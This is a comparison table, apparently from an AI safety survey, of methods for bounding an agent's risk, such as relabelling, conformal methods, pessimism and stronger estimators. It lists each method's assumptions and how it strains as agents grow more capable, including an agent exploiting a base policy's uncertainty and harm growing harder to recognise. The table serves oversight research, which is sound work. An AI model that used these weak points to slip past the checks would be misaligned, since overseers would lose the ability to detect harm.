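| Method | What it offers | Main assumption | Strain from greater capability | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Low error on the states the policy visits | Correct labels for new behaviour | Harm is rarer and harder to recognise | Games, robots, language models |
| Online recalibration | Long-run calibration on any sequence | Every outcome becomes known | Hidden or irreversible harm | No language-model agents |
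| Conformal methods | A limit on the average or likely risk | Known weights and a stable world | Weights become extreme, tasks change | Language models answering questions |
| Limits on policy change | A limit on how much rare harm can grow | A base policy that is truly safe | The agent exploits the base policy's uncertainty | Language-model training |
| Pessimism | Fewer underestimates | Errors smaller than the margin | More unfamiliar states, more blocked actions | Mainly simulated robots |
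| Cautious hypotheses | A bound on the risk of each action | The truth is among the hypotheses | More possible behaviour to cover | A ten-option game |
| Stronger estimator | A smaller gap in ability | Errors that differ from the agent's | Models' mistakes overlap more | Language-model judges |
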